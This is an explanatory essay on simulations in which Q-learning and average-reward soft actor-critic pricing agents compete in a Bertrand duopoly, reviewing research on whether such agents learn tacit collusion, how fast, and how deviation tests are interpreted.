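# Soft actor-critic agents and collusive pricing: what the simulations show

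## The pricing game and what Q-learning agents did in it

Many firms let software set their prices, and some of that software learns by trial and error which prices earn the most. Can two such programs, each maximising only its own firm's profit, learn to collude, that is, to hold prices above the competitive level together? If so, how many rounds of trading does it take?

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that competition authorities typically pursue explicit agreements, and two programs that never communicate have no such agreement to find. Firms rarely disclose their pricing software, and collusion is hard to recognise from market prices alone. Much of the evidence therefore comes from simulations, in which researchers put learning programs, or agents, into a small artificial market and record the prices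 they charge. The standard agent uses Q-learning, a simple method from 1989.

### The market

The market is a Bertrand duopoly, in which two firms sell competing products and set their prices at the same time. They do this repeatedly, and after each round, called a period, each firm sees both prices and its own profit.

Buyers respond according to a logit demand function, a formula that economists often fit to real industries. If firm $i$ charges $p_i$ and its rival charges $p_j$, firm $i$ sells

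$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu} + e^{(a-p_j)/\mu} + 1}$$

and earns $\pi_i = (p_i - c)\,q_i$. Here $a$ is the quality of the product and $c$ is the cost of making one unit. The number $\mu$ measures how different the two products are in buyers' eyes: the closer it is to zero, the more readily buyers switch to the cheaper one. The 1 in the denominator stands for buying from neither firm. In the baseline of Calvano and colleagues, $a = 2$, $\mu = 0.25$ and $c = 1$.

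The game has two benchmark prices. At the Bertrand-Nash price, neither firm can gain in a single round by changing only its own price. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) puts this price at 1.473, with a profit of 0.223 per firm. It is above cost because the firms' products differ. The monopoly price, 1.925, maximises the firms' joint profit and earns each firm 0.337, about 51% more. Any price above 1.473 is supracompetitive, whatever its cause.

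Now suppose the rival charges the monopoly price. The static best response, the price that earns most in the current round given the rival's price, is about 1.66. Putting the numbers into the demand formula gives this:

| | Firm's price | Rival's price | Firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the Bertrand-Nash price | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
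| The firm undercuts | 1.66 | 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.201 |

A firm that undercuts the monopoly price raises its profit for that round by 22% and leaves its rival worse off than under ordinary competition. If the game lasted only one round, both firms would have reason to undercut, and the monopoly price would not hold.

When the game is repeated, the rival can respond to a price cut by charging the Bertrand-Nash price. The firm that undercut gains 0.075 once, then loses 0.114 in each period of low prices. With a discount factor of 0.95 (a unit of profit next period is worth 0.95 of a unit today), one period of low prices is enough to outweigh the gain. If the low prices last forever, the threat deters any firm whose discount factor is above roughly 0.4.

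Tacit collusion means supracompetitive prices held up, without communication, by the expectation that undercutting will bring punishment. It needs a reward-punishment scheme, a pricing rule that answers a rival's price cut with low prices and later returns to high ones. Two agents might also charge high prices without colluding, because neither has discovered that undercutting pays. Calvano and colleagues cite an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, where Q-learning agents chose quantities instead of prices. Those agents held back output even when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits, so punishment could not work. They held back more than the far-sighted agents did, which looks like a failure to learn.

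The usual yardstick in this literature is called the profit gain. Let $\pi^N$ stand for what a firm earns at the Bertrand-Nash price, $\pi^M$ for what it earns at the monopoly price, and $\bar\pi$ for what the two firms earn on average once the agents have settled down. The profit gain is then

$$(\bar\pi - \pi^N) \,/\, (\pi^M - \pi^N).$$

Zero means competition and one means monopoly. The profit gain measures how high profits are and nothing else. As den Boer and colleagues object, two agents that always charged the monopoly price, come what may, would score one, although either could undercut the other with impunity.

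### How a Q-learning agent sets prices

A Q-learning agent keeps a table with one cell for each price it could charge in each situation, or state. Each cell holds an estimate of the discounted profit from charging that price in that state and choosing well from then on. Calvano and colleagues allowed 15 prices, evenly spaced from 1.428 to 1.970, and let each agent remember the two prices from the previous period. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 states with 15 possible prices in each, so the table has 3,375 cells.

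After each period the agent revises one cell, the one for the state it was in and the price it charged:

$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

The bracket adds the profit just earned to the highest estimate in the new state $s'$, discounted by $\delta = 0.95$. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the cell moves towards that sum.

One update changes a cell's value only slightly. Suppose $\alpha = 0.15$ and a cell holds 5.60, roughly the value of both firms pricing at random forever. If the agent earns the monopoly profit of 0.337 and the best cell in the next state also holds 5.60, the cell's new value is 5.61. Earning the monopoly profit forever would be worth 6.75, so the cell and its neighbours need many more visits.

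To visit every cell, the agent must sometimes charge prices that look bad. In period $t$ it picks a price at random with probability $e^{-\beta t}$, and otherwise it picks the price with the highest value in the current state. In the setting Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, $\beta$ is 0.000004, so the agent still prices at random about two thirds of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2% of the time after a million.

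This long random phase makes collusion possible but also holds it back. A rival that prices at random doesn't punish anything, and den Boer and colleagues calculate that the best reply to it is to charge 1.58 in every state, a rule with no reward or punishment. Agents can begin to learn a reward-punishment scheme only once most of the randomness has gone.

### What Calvano and colleagues found

The experiments covered every combination of 100 values of $\alpha$ and 100 values of $\beta$, with 1,000 sessions (complete simulation runs) for each combination. A session counted as converged when neither agent's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 consecutive periods. Nearly all sessions converged, taking from 400,000 to several million periods. The average was 850,000 periods for values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the middle of their ranges.

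The profit gain was between 70% and 90% across the whole range and averaged 85% in the closely examined setting. It was still 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

To find out whether punishment supported these high prices, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained agent to undercut for a single period and checked whether it earned more than it would have without the cut. When the agent cut its price to the static best response, the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. In sessions that had settled at a price of 1.78, one of the most common outcomes, the rival responded by cutting its own price about 13%, to roughly 1.54, and prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. The agent that had undercut lost 3–4% of its discounted profit on average. After a small forced cut, both agents priced even lower in the next period before raising their prices again, which would not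 happen if prices simply drifted back to their resting point.

They also removed the conditions that make punishment possible. When the discount factor was lowered to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, of which the coarseness of the price grid alone can produce about 12 percentage points. The profit gain was not much higher for agents with no memory of past prices. So these agents price close to competitively when competition is the only equilibrium, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are just bad at learning.

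The remaining check compared each agent's play with the best possible reply to its rival's final policy (the rule that turns last period's prices into the next price). In about half of the sessions, both agents played a best reply along the path that prices took. When agents fell short, the average loss was only 0.2%. This seems like the strongest evidence in the paper, because undercutting a high price raises profit immediately, so a high price can only be a best reply if undercutting lowers profit later. However, the evidence covers only about half of the sessions, and away from the usual path the agents almost never played optimally.

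### Objections

An obvious objection is that the agents take too long to learn. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, takes an hour as a realistic period, since prices changed about that often in a study of German petrol stations. At that rate, a million periods would last 114 years. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise well before convergence and that firms could train their agents offline first. But when they paired trained agents with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, so the agents had mostly learned to coordinate with one particular rival. The gain then recovered to a somewhat lower level than before, in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

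den Boer and colleagues turn the delay into a sharper objection. At a discount factor of 0.95, everything an agent earns after period 165 makes up less than 0.1% of its total discounted profit. During those 165 periods the agents price at random almost without exception. They do earn more than the Bertrand-Nash profit, but only because most of the 15 permitted prices lie above the Bertrand-Nash price. By the agents' own objective, then, the collusive profits are worth practically nothing. Raising the discount factor towards one would stretch the horizon, but in a simplified version of the game the share of sessions ending in collusive equilibria then fell to zero.

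That simplified version has only two prices, Bertrand-Nash and monopoly, so each firm has 16 possible policies, and den Boer and colleagues could find every equilibrium by computer. About 43% of the 1,000 sessions ended with both agents using the same punishing policy, usually "win-stay, lose-shift", which charges the high price if both firms charged the same price last time and the low price otherwise. About 4% ended in permanent competition, and 53% ended in pairs of policies that were not equilibria. Yet both firms charged the monopoly price about 75% of the time, so a good part of the high pricing was not supported by a collusive equilibrium. Den Boer and colleagues say only that nobody has shown the shares to be different with 15 prices, not that they are the same.

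They also construct an example in which the deviation test wrongly suggests punishment. Firm A charges the high price unless it has just undercut firm B. Firm B charges the high price unless A has just undercut it. If A is forced to cut its price once, both firms charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high price, and A loses profit overall. This looks like punishment. But A never reacts when B undercuts, so B could undercut in every period and earn 0.368 instead of 0.337. The example is a good reason to distrust averaged price paths, but it weakens the rest of the argument less, because forcing B to cut its price or calculating B's best reply would show that B can profitably undercut A.

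Den Boer and colleagues tested whether a firm would choose Q-learning over Exp3, a well-known algorithm that ignores the rival's past prices and shifts probability towards those of its own prices that have earned well. They scored both on discounted profit over the whole run, again with 0 for Bertrand-Nash and 1 for monopoly. At a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learning agents scored 0.49 each. A firm that switched to Exp3 scored 0.62 and pushed its Q-learning rival down to 0.26. If both switched, they scored 0.37 each, so the choice of algorithm is itself a prisoner's dilemma. At a discount factor of 0.95, switching made no difference because neither algorithm had time to learn anything.

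Firms that keep Q-learning can still change its settings. In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) gave each of two designers 1,000 combinations of learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor to choose from, and simulated all one million pairings. In only one pairing, each designer's choice was the best reply to the other's, and prices there were slightly above the competitive level. The result doesn't transfer directly to the logit market, because in their market the cheaper firm takes every customer and their agents never stop exploring. But it suggests that the high prices in most simulations are partly due to giving the agents identical settings.

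Another criticism concerns what the agents learn from. A Q-learning agent learns only about the price it charged. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) calls this asynchronous learning and compares it with synchronous learning, where the agent also works out what every other price would have earned against the rival's price and updates all its estimates together. In the paper's simple market, asynchronous agents could end up close to the monopoly price, while synchronous updating could bring prices back to the competitive level. In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023), the competitive result is for agents that put no weight on future profits. The threat of punishment can't affect such agents, so their high prices under asynchronous learning must come from missing information.

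Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that this can happen when agents start with a table full of zeros and explore for a limited time, choosing prices at random but favouring those with higher estimated values. If both agents happen to charge the same high price throughout that phase, its estimated value grows with each profit, while the estimated values of lower prices stay at zero because neither agent has tried them. When exploration ends, each agent picks the price with the highest estimated value, so it charges the high price forever and never learns that undercutting would be more profitable.

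The proof shows that this happens with positive probability, but its lower bound is very crude. With two firms and 15 prices, the bound is at most about 1 in 50,000, so it doesn't estimate how often lock-in occurs. The same argument works for the Bertrand-Nash price, so chance in the exploration phase can lock agents into competition too. Chance lock-in probably doesn't explain what Calvano and colleagues saw, because their agents tried each price in each state about 20 times through random exploration alone. Chica and colleagues themselves say that after exploration that long, high prices persist because of what agents have learned about punishment.

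### The conjecture about faster algorithms

Calvano and colleagues attributed the slowness to Q-learning itself. Profit varies smoothly with price, so a good result at 1.70 is also evidence about 1.66. A Q-learning agent ignores this because it treats the 15 prices as unrelated labels and revises one cell at a time. They conjectured that an algorithm that estimates values as a smooth function would learn faster, because it would revise its estimates for neighbouring prices together. They had avoided them because such algorithms require somewhat arbitrary design choices, such as the shape of a neural network, and are harder to interpret.

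den Boer and colleagues were doubtful. Getting from 400,000 periods down to their horizon of 165 would take a more than 2,400-fold speed-up, which they thought might be beyond even the most sophisticated algorithms. Frick put the conjecture to the test with soft actor-critic, a method built on neural networks, and reports that some pairs of agents reached collusive prices within about 50,000 periods.

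## How an average-reward soft actor-critic agent sets prices

*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced the algorithm for control problems such as moving a robot's joints, where each action is a number on a continuous scale and trials are expensive. A revised version, from *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), trained a four-legged robot to walk in about two hours. Prices are also on a continuous scale, so the algorithm needs few changes for the pricing game.

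The agent uses neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable weights, instead of a table. One network, the actor, turns last period's prices into a probability distribution for the next price. Two others, the critics, estimate how valuable each price is in each state.

### One period

The agent's state is the pair of prices from the previous period. The actor takes these two numbers and outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, from which the agent draws a number $u$. Since $u$ can be arbitrarily large, the agent applies the hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and then stretches the result over the permitted band of prices:

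$$p = p_{\text{low}} + \frac{\tanh(u) + 1}{2}\,(p_{\text{high}} - p_{\text{low}})$$

In Frick's simulations, the allowed prices run from 1.428 to 1.970, as on the Q-learning agents' grid, but the soft actor-critic agent can charge any price in between. A draw of 0 gives a price of 1.70, and a draw of 1 gives 1.91.

After both firms have set their prices, the agent observes its profit and stores the old state $s$, its price $p$, its profit $\pi$ and the new state $s'$ as one record in a replay buffer, which holds the latest 100,000 records. The agent prices at random for the first 128 periods just to collect records. From then on, after every period, it draws 128 records at random from the buffer and uses them to adjust the temperature, the actor and the critics.

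### What the networks learn

Soft actor-critic maximises profit plus an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how spread out the policy is:

$$H(s) = -\mathbb{E}_{p \sim \sigma}\left[\log \sigma(p|s)\right]$$

Here $\sigma(p|s)$ is the probability density that the policy gives to price $p$ in state $s$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prices drawn from the policy. In each period the agent's reward is $\pi + \tau H(s)$, its profit plus a bonus weighted by the temperature $\tau$ (written $\alpha$ in most papers). The bonus keeps the agent experimenting and seems to make learning more reliable. When Haarnoja and colleagues removed it and made the policy deterministic, results on a simulated humanoid varied much more between random seeds.

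The actor adjusts its weights to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{buffer},\; p \sim \sigma}\left[Q(s,p) - \tau \log \sigma(p|s)\right],$$

where $Q(s,p)$ is the critics' estimate of the value of charging $p$ in state $s$. If the policy could take any shape, the best one would give each price a density proportional to $e^{Q(s,p)/\tau}$. Suppose one price is worth 0.1 more than another. At a temperature of 0.05 the agent would charge the better price about seven times as often, and at 0.5 only 1.2 times as often. The actor can only approximate this ideal shape, because it has to work with a normal distribution.

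The critics are smooth functions of price, so the agent can calculate whether a slightly higher price would raise the estimated value and, if so, shift its policy toward higher prices.

Each critic adjusts its weights to bring $Q(s,p)$ closer to a target:

$$y = \pi - \hat\pi + \bar Q(s',p') - \tau \log \sigma(p'|s')$$

The first two terms are the profit in the stored record minus the agent's estimate $\hat\pi$ of its average profit per period. The agent draws a new price $p'$ from its current policy in the new state, and the last term is the entropy bonus for $p'$. $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the critics. Without this copy, every adjustment to a critic would immediately change that critic's target, which can make learning unstable. The original algorithm has no $\hat\pi$ and multiplies everything after the profit by a discount factor. Frick's printed formula attaches the bonus to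 the current price instead of $p'$. If implemented as printed, it would count that bonus twice, once in the critic and once in the actor, though the automatic temperature should largely offset this.

The agent has two critics because an actor trained to choose prices with high estimated values tends to choose ones the critic has overestimated. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore use the lower of the two estimates. Frick averages them, as does the pseudocode for the actor's update in the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Averaging reduces noise but doesn't lower the estimate systematically, so it probably protects less well against overestimation.

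The temperature follows its own rule:

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau - \lambda\,(H - \bar H)$$

$H$ is the policy's average entropy over the batch, $\bar H$ is a target and $\lambda$ is a step size. If the policy is less random than the target, the temperature rises and the objective puts more weight on randomness. The first version of the algorithm used a fixed temperature, and its performance depended heavily on the scale of the rewards. With small rewards the policy stayed close to uniform, and with large ones it became nearly deterministic too early and stopped improving.

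Frick's target entropy is −1, following a convention of Haarnoja and colleagues, who set the target to minus the number of quantities the agent chooses. The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, since a uniform distribution of width $w$ has entropy $\log w$. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (2024) points out that the convention ignores the scale of the actions. If the permitted range is 0.01 wide, even a completely random policy has an entropy below −1, so the temperature grows without limit. On the scale from −1 to 1, an entropy of −1 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.09. If Frick measures entropy on that scale, as Haarnoja and colleagues do, the standard deviation of the price is about 0.024. An agent at its target entropy would then keep experimenting indefinitely, but mostly within 0.05 of its usual price.

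### Average profit instead of discounted profit

Discounting is awkward when periods are short, because a discount factor such as 0.99 per period then implies more impatience than any firm has. If a period lasts an hour, a year has 8,760 periods, and a unit of profit a year from now is worth $0.99^{8760}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-39}$, today.

A more plausible yearly factor of 0.95 requires an hourly factor of about 0.999994. At that factor, earning the monopoly profit of 0.337 forever is worth about 57,500, while a price cut followed by one period of punishment changes that total by about 0.04. The critics would have to estimate values in the tens of thousands to within a few hundredths.

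Frick gives a second reason, based on work by Naik and colleagues. One policy may earn more discounted profit than another from some starting prices and less from others. With a table this is harmless, because at least one policy is best in every state and the table can represent it. A neural network may be unable to represent such a policy, and then the goal of maximising discounted profit doesn't determine which of the remaining policies is best.

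The average-reward objective ranks policies by a single number, the long-run average profit per period:

$$\bar\pi(\sigma) = \lim_{N \to \infty} \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \pi_t\right]$$

This only works if the average reward doesn't depend on the starting prices. A pair of policies that could settle at either a high or a low price would violate that condition once the randomness is switched off.

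A single price cut has no effect on an average over infinitely many periods, so the critics measure its consequences by adding up how far each profit from then on lies above or below the average. Suppose both firms charge the monopoly price and $\hat\pi$ is 0.337. Without the entropy bonus, another period at that price adds nothing. Undercutting adds $0.412 - 0.337 = 0.075$. If both firms then charge the Bertrand-Nash price for one period before returning to the monopoly price, that period adds $0.223 - 0.337 = -0.114$. The price cut is therefore worth −0.039, and accurate critics would assign it a lower value than the monopoly price. If the rival did not respond to the cut, it would be worth +0.075.

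The agent also has to estimate the average itself. Frick starts the estimate at zero and updates it every period:

$$\hat\pi \leftarrow (1-\lambda_R)\,\hat\pi + \lambda_R\left[\pi + \bar Q(s',p') - \bar Q(s,p)\right]$$

The learning rate $\lambda_R$ is 0.01. The two values in the bracket correct for profits that are unusual for a reason, such as a price cut. In the example, undercutting earns 0.412, which on its own would raise the estimate. But the value of the next state is −0.114 and the value of the cut was −0.039, so the bracket equals $0.412 - 0.114 + 0.039 = 0.337$, and the estimate does not change.

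The new objective also removes den Boer and colleagues' objection that collusive profits come too late to matter to the agent, because a long-run average gives zero weight to any finite learning phase. The delay still matters to a firm, since 50,000 periods at one period an hour is almost six years, and the firm's owners care about profits in those years.

### What the proofs and benchmarks cover

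Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) prove in *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* that if an agent replaces its policy with one whose density is proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$, the long-run average of reward plus entropy bonus never falls, and it rises unless the policy was already optimal. They also show that repeated critic updates converge to the correct values when the policy stays fixed and its average reward is known.

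Neither result shows convergence for the full algorithm, in which the networks are approximate and all change at once. Adamczyk and colleagues leave that to future work. The original algorithm has a similar gap, because Haarnoja and colleagues prove convergence for exact calculations with a finite number of actions and then replace those calculations with neural networks.

Adamczyk and colleagues tested their algorithm on six simulated movement tasks, including a running cheetah, a swimmer and a humanoid. Averaged over 20 random seeds, it learned faster and ended with higher rewards than three earlier average-reward algorithms, which made little progress on some of the harder tasks. It also beat ordinary soft actor-critic on the tasks where they compared the two. Discounting mattered on the swimmer task, where ordinary soft actor-critic did poorly with the usual discount factor of 0.99 and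 succeeded only after careful tuning.

These benchmarks don't test Frick's exact algorithm, because Adamczyk and colleagues keep the temperature fixed, use the lower of the two critics' estimates, and include the entropy bonus in the average they subtract. An earlier average-reward version, RVI-SAC, published by Hisaki and Ono in 2024, derives the average reward from the value estimates themselves through relative value iteration. Adamczyk and colleagues learned of it only after submitting their paper and didn't compare the two in detail.

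All these proofs assume a single learner in an environment whose rules don't change, which is a bigger limitation for pricing. A pricing agent's environment includes its rival, which is also learning. The same price in the same state may start a price war in period 5,000 and bring no reaction in period 40,000, because the rival has learned in between. An update that would improve the agent's policy against a fixed rival can therefore make it worse. Frick accepts that there is no general guarantee that such agents reach a Nash equilibrium, or even a stable policy, so simulations are needed to find out whether they do.

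### Why it could learn faster than Q-learning

Because the agent sets continuous prices, it can match or slightly undercut its rival without a finer price grid, which would add cells for a Q-learning agent to fill. It also generalises to nearby prices, the advantage that Calvano and colleagues conjectured. The agent's speed can't come from having fewer numbers to learn, because Frick's actor alone has about a million weights, while the Q-learning table has 3,375 cells.

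Frick compares this to the synchronous learning of Asker and colleagues. But a synchronous agent calculates the profits it would have earned at other prices, whereas a soft actor-critic agent only extrapolates from prices it has charged, and the extrapolation can be wrong. Frick notes that if high prices have been profitable in the states the agent usually visits, the network may also favor them in states where a rival has just undercut the agent. The agent then charges high prices without punishing the rival.

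Reusing old records probably matters a lot too. A typical Q-learning agent uses each experience once and makes about 850,000 updates. A soft actor-critic agent that uses 128 records per period makes about 6.4 million uses of its records in 50,000 periods, so it needs fewer periods of trading but not necessarily less computation.

The remaining difference is exploration. Frick's agents have only 128 periods of forced random pricing, much shorter than the random phase that slows Q-learning agents. After that, the entropy target applies to the average over states, so an agent can price precisely in one state and experiment in another. Frick suggests that agents will experiment more in states they have rarely visited, but the objective doesn't guarantee this. The policy spreads out where the critics' estimates are similar for many prices. This can happen in a familiar state, and in an unfamiliar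 one the estimates can wrongly favor a few prices.

### Frick's settings and the memory of early play

Frick's settings differ from the defaults of Haarnoja and colleagues in several ways:

| Setting | Haarnoja and colleagues | Frick |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the two critics | The lower one | The average |
| Records per batch | 256 | 128 |
| Replay buffer | 1,000,000 records | 100,000 records |
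| Units per hidden layer | 256 | 1,024 in the actor, 256 in the critics |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.03 for the actor, 0.003 for the critics and temperature |
| Target entropy | −1 per action dimension | −1 |
| Future rewards | Discount factor of 0.99 | No discounting |

The actor's learning rate is 100 times the default. Frick chose the settings after a random search but does not state what the search selected for. If it selected for stable high prices, the results would make collusion look more typical of the algorithm than it is.

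Frick starts the critics' estimates at about 10, far above any realistic value, to encourage exploration, but this probably has less effect than intended. It works with discounting because the estimate for a price falls once the agent has tried it. Under the average-reward objective, Adamczyk and colleagues point out that adding the same constant to every value gives an equally valid solution. The starting value of 10 appears in both the estimate and its target, so it cancels out.

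The buffer holds 100,000 records and a baseline run lasts 50,000 periods, so the agent never discards anything. In the last period, on average, half of the batch still comes from the first 25,000 periods. The agent also uses early records more often, because they spend longer in the buffer. By the end of the run, it has used a record from period 1,000 about 500 times and one from period 25,000 about 90 times.

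Reusing old records would be harmless in a fixed environment. Here, the profit in an old record is still correct for the two prices charged, but the rival may no longer respond to the same state the way the record shows. Frick notes that replay buffers were designed for environments without other learners and treats the buffer's size as a way of smoothing out the rival's changes.

The old records may matter most for large price cuts. The static best response to the monopoly price is 0.265 below it, or about 11 standard deviations if the policy's spread is near 0.024. A settled agent will almost never try such a cut by chance, so it estimates what the cut would earn mostly from early play. If the estimate is too high, the actor will move towards lower prices and the agent will discover the mistake. If it is too low, the agent has no reason to try the cut, and it could go on charging a high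 price even after its rival has stopped punishing cuts.

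## What happened when soft actor-critic agents competed

Frick put two soft actor-critic agents into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used, with the same demand and costs and a memory of one period. Frick ran 100 sessions of 50,000 periods, each starting from a different random seed. The agents shared no networks, and each received only the market prices and its own profit.

The entropy target keeps the agents' policies random, so their prices never stop moving. Frick therefore fixed the length of a session in advance, choosing 50,000 periods as a reasonable time to convergence. Runs of up to a million periods gave similar profits and similar responses to price cuts.

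The comparison with Q-learning is still a little imprecise. Q-learning sessions counted as converged only after 100,000 stable periods, so none could have converged within 50,000. The December 2025 version of Frick's paper claims a speed-up of two orders of magnitude, but going from an average of 850,000 periods to 50,000 is a 17-fold speed-up.

### Prices and profits

Early on, the agents undercut each other, and the average profit gain fell nearly to zero, the Bertrand-Nash level. The average then climbed steadily, although profit gains in individual sessions swung widely. Calvano and colleagues had seen the same fall and rise with Q-learning.

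By the end, the profit gain ranged from about 10% to 60% across sessions, with a mean of about 30%. It exceeded 50% in about one session in ten.

A profit gain of 30% corresponds to a modest price increase. Under the demand formula, both firms earn it by charging about 1.56, 6% above the Bertrand-Nash price of 1.473 and far below the monopoly price of 1.925. The Q-learning agents had reached a profit gain of 85%. The soft actor-critic agents needed far fewer periods but ended up much closer to competitive pricing.

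They also earned less than they would have by pricing at random. Frick puts the profit gain from uniformly random prices at 40%. Averaging the demand formula over the permitted prices gives closer to 50%, the figure in Frick's 2022 master's thesis, *Autonomous Pricing using Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*. Profits alone therefore can't show that these agents learned to collude, and the case for collusion depends on how they respond to price cuts.

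### The deviation test

Frick tests each pair of agents as follows:

1. Stop both agents from learning and switch off their randomness, so that each charges the mean price of its policy.
2. Start from the average of the last 50 prices and let the agents play for 50 periods to settle down.
3. Force one agent to charge the static best response to its rival's last price for a single period.
4. Let both agents follow their own policies again.
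5. Compare the profits of the agent that undercut with what it would have earned without the cut.

Each agent takes a turn at undercutting, so 100 sessions produce 200 results. Frick counts a cut as unprofitable if it earns nothing extra or loses money, and treats an unprofitable cut as a sign of Nash equilibrium. The December 2025 version compares profits over ten periods with a discount factor of 0.95, chosen to match the Q-learning experiments. The agents don't discount future profits, so Frick considers the comparison somewhat unfair to them.

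That version gives these results:

| Period | Share of cuts that were unprofitable (95% interval) | 25th percentile of gains | Median gain | 75th percentile | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 45% (38–52%) | −0.095% | 0.011% | 0.14% | 0.084% |
| 20,000 | 38% (31–45%) | −0.089% | 0.048% | 0.62% | 0.25% |
| 30,000 | 31% (24–37%) | −0.012% | 0.096% | 0.9% | 1% |
| 40,000 | 35% (28–41%) | −0.048% | 0.071% | 0.46% | 0.48% |
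| 50,000 | 39% (32–46%) | −0.066% | 0.025% | 0.25% | 0.071% |

In the abstract of the October 2026 revision, Frick reports that 36% of agents could not profit from undercutting at the end of the run. In both versions, most agents still could. In the December 2025 figures, the share that could not was no higher at the end of the run than at 10,000 periods.

Frick attributes the high early share to low early prices. After 10,000 periods, prices are so close to Bertrand-Nash that a single-period price cut can't earn much. As prices rise, agents become easier to exploit, and the share falls. It recovers once some agents have learned to punish price cuts.

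The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the recovery is thin. The intervals for 30,000 and 50,000 periods overlap. They are probably also too narrow, because Frick resamples the 200 results as if they were independent, even though the two agents in each session learned by playing each other. Longer runs show the same pattern, so more time doesn't seem to help the agents that fail. Frick attributes the failures to the general instability of deep reinforcement learning, where failure rates of around half are common.

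### What a pass means

An agent can pass the test without any punishment. If both firms charge the Bertrand-Nash price, the static best response is that same price, so the forced "cut" changes nothing and counts as unprofitable. This matters at 50,000 periods as well as at 10,000, because some sessions end with profit gains of only 10%.

The demand formula shows how little there is to gain from undercutting at these prices:

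| Profit gain | Price both firms charge | Extra profit from the best cut, in that round | The same gain averaged over 100 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.50 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 1.56 | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 60% | 1.66 | 4% | 0.04% |
| 100% | 1.925 | 22% | 0.22% |

At a price of 1.56, a very small reaction is enough to deter a cut. If both firms charged just 0.007 less in the following period, the gain from the cut would disappear. Passing the test at this price is therefore much weaker evidence of an agent's ability to punish than passing at 1.80 would be. It is also a little surprising that most agents fail.

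The last column shows how small the gain from a single cut is when averaged over many periods. In the abstract of the October 2026 revision, Frick writes that where punishment doesn't support high prices, profitable deviations are typically worth hundredths of a percent. Gains that small can occur without any punishment, so they don't show that the agents had almost reached an equilibrium. Over 100 periods, against a rival that never reacts, the best single cut from 1.56 yields only about 0.01%, and the best from 1.66 yields 0.04%. An actual competitor facing such a rival could undercut in every period and keep the full 0.9% or 4%.

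According to the same abstract, punishments make price cuts unprofitable "in 36% of simulations", and high prices there are mutual best responses. However, the 36% is a share of the 200 results, two per simulation (one for each agent). High prices can be mutual best responses only if both agents in a simulation lose by undercutting. Without a count by simulation, the share in which both lose could be anywhere from 0% (if it was never both agents) to 36% (if it was always both or neither). It would be about 13% if the two agents' results were independent.

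The difference matters because one agent may punish price cuts while the other doesn't, and the first can then undercut the second indefinitely. Even if both agents pass the test, that doesn't establish that either is playing a best response, because the test tries only one size of cut, lasting one period. Calvano and colleagues went further and calculated the best possible reply to each rival's final policy.

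Frick finds that agents in sessions that pass tend to earn more, which is some evidence against the idea that passing just reflects low prices. The correlation between passing and the profit gain is 0.20, compared with 0.12 for Q-learning. That is still weak, since passing accounts for only about 4% of the variation in profits.

### How the agents punish

In the sessions that pass, the rival responds to the cut with one period of low prices, and then both agents gradually return to the old level. An agent that remembers only the last prices can't track how long a punishment has lasted. Frick finds that the agents match each other instead. When one cuts its price, the other follows. When both have charged the same low price, each responds with a slightly higher one, and they repeat this until they reach the old level. The recovery works only if both raise their prices together.

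Prices varied less from session to session than they had with Q-learning, and they rarely rose above their starting level as they recovered from the forced cut. In about half of all sessions, prices alternated between two levels after the cut, but the swings were small and died out.

These price paths are weaker evidence than they look because Frick plots only sessions in which the cut was unprofitable. Above the Bertrand-Nash price, the cut raises profit immediately, so it can be unprofitable overall only if profit falls afterwards. Selecting these sessions therefore almost guarantees that the plots show low prices after the cut. About 20% of the simulations with profitable cuts show the same pattern, but the punishment is too mild to deter undercutting and doesn't get stronger with more learning. Frick leaves these simulations out, which is the cautious choice when counting equilibria.

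Low prices after a disturbance may not be a punishment for undercutting. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, observe that pricing algorithms also start price wars after a rival *raises* its price. They note that this can happen in an equilibrium, but it isn't how people usually imagine a cartel working. Frick thinks a truly collusive strategy should punish every departure, including price increases.

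Frick takes one representative session and starts the agents from many different pairs of prices to see how their policies behave away from their usual prices. The prices always end up at one of two resting points, one well above the Bertrand-Nash price and the other close to it. The agents return to the high point after a small price cut, but after a large one they move to the low point and stay there, so the punishment is permanent. Other sessions have either one or two resting points, in different places.

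With the randomness switched off, long-run profit in this session therefore depends on the starting prices, which violates the condition that the average-reward objective relies on. During training, the randomness might move the agents from one point to the other, but this could take a very long time because they mostly explore nearby prices.

### More firms, and an algorithm that doesn't punish

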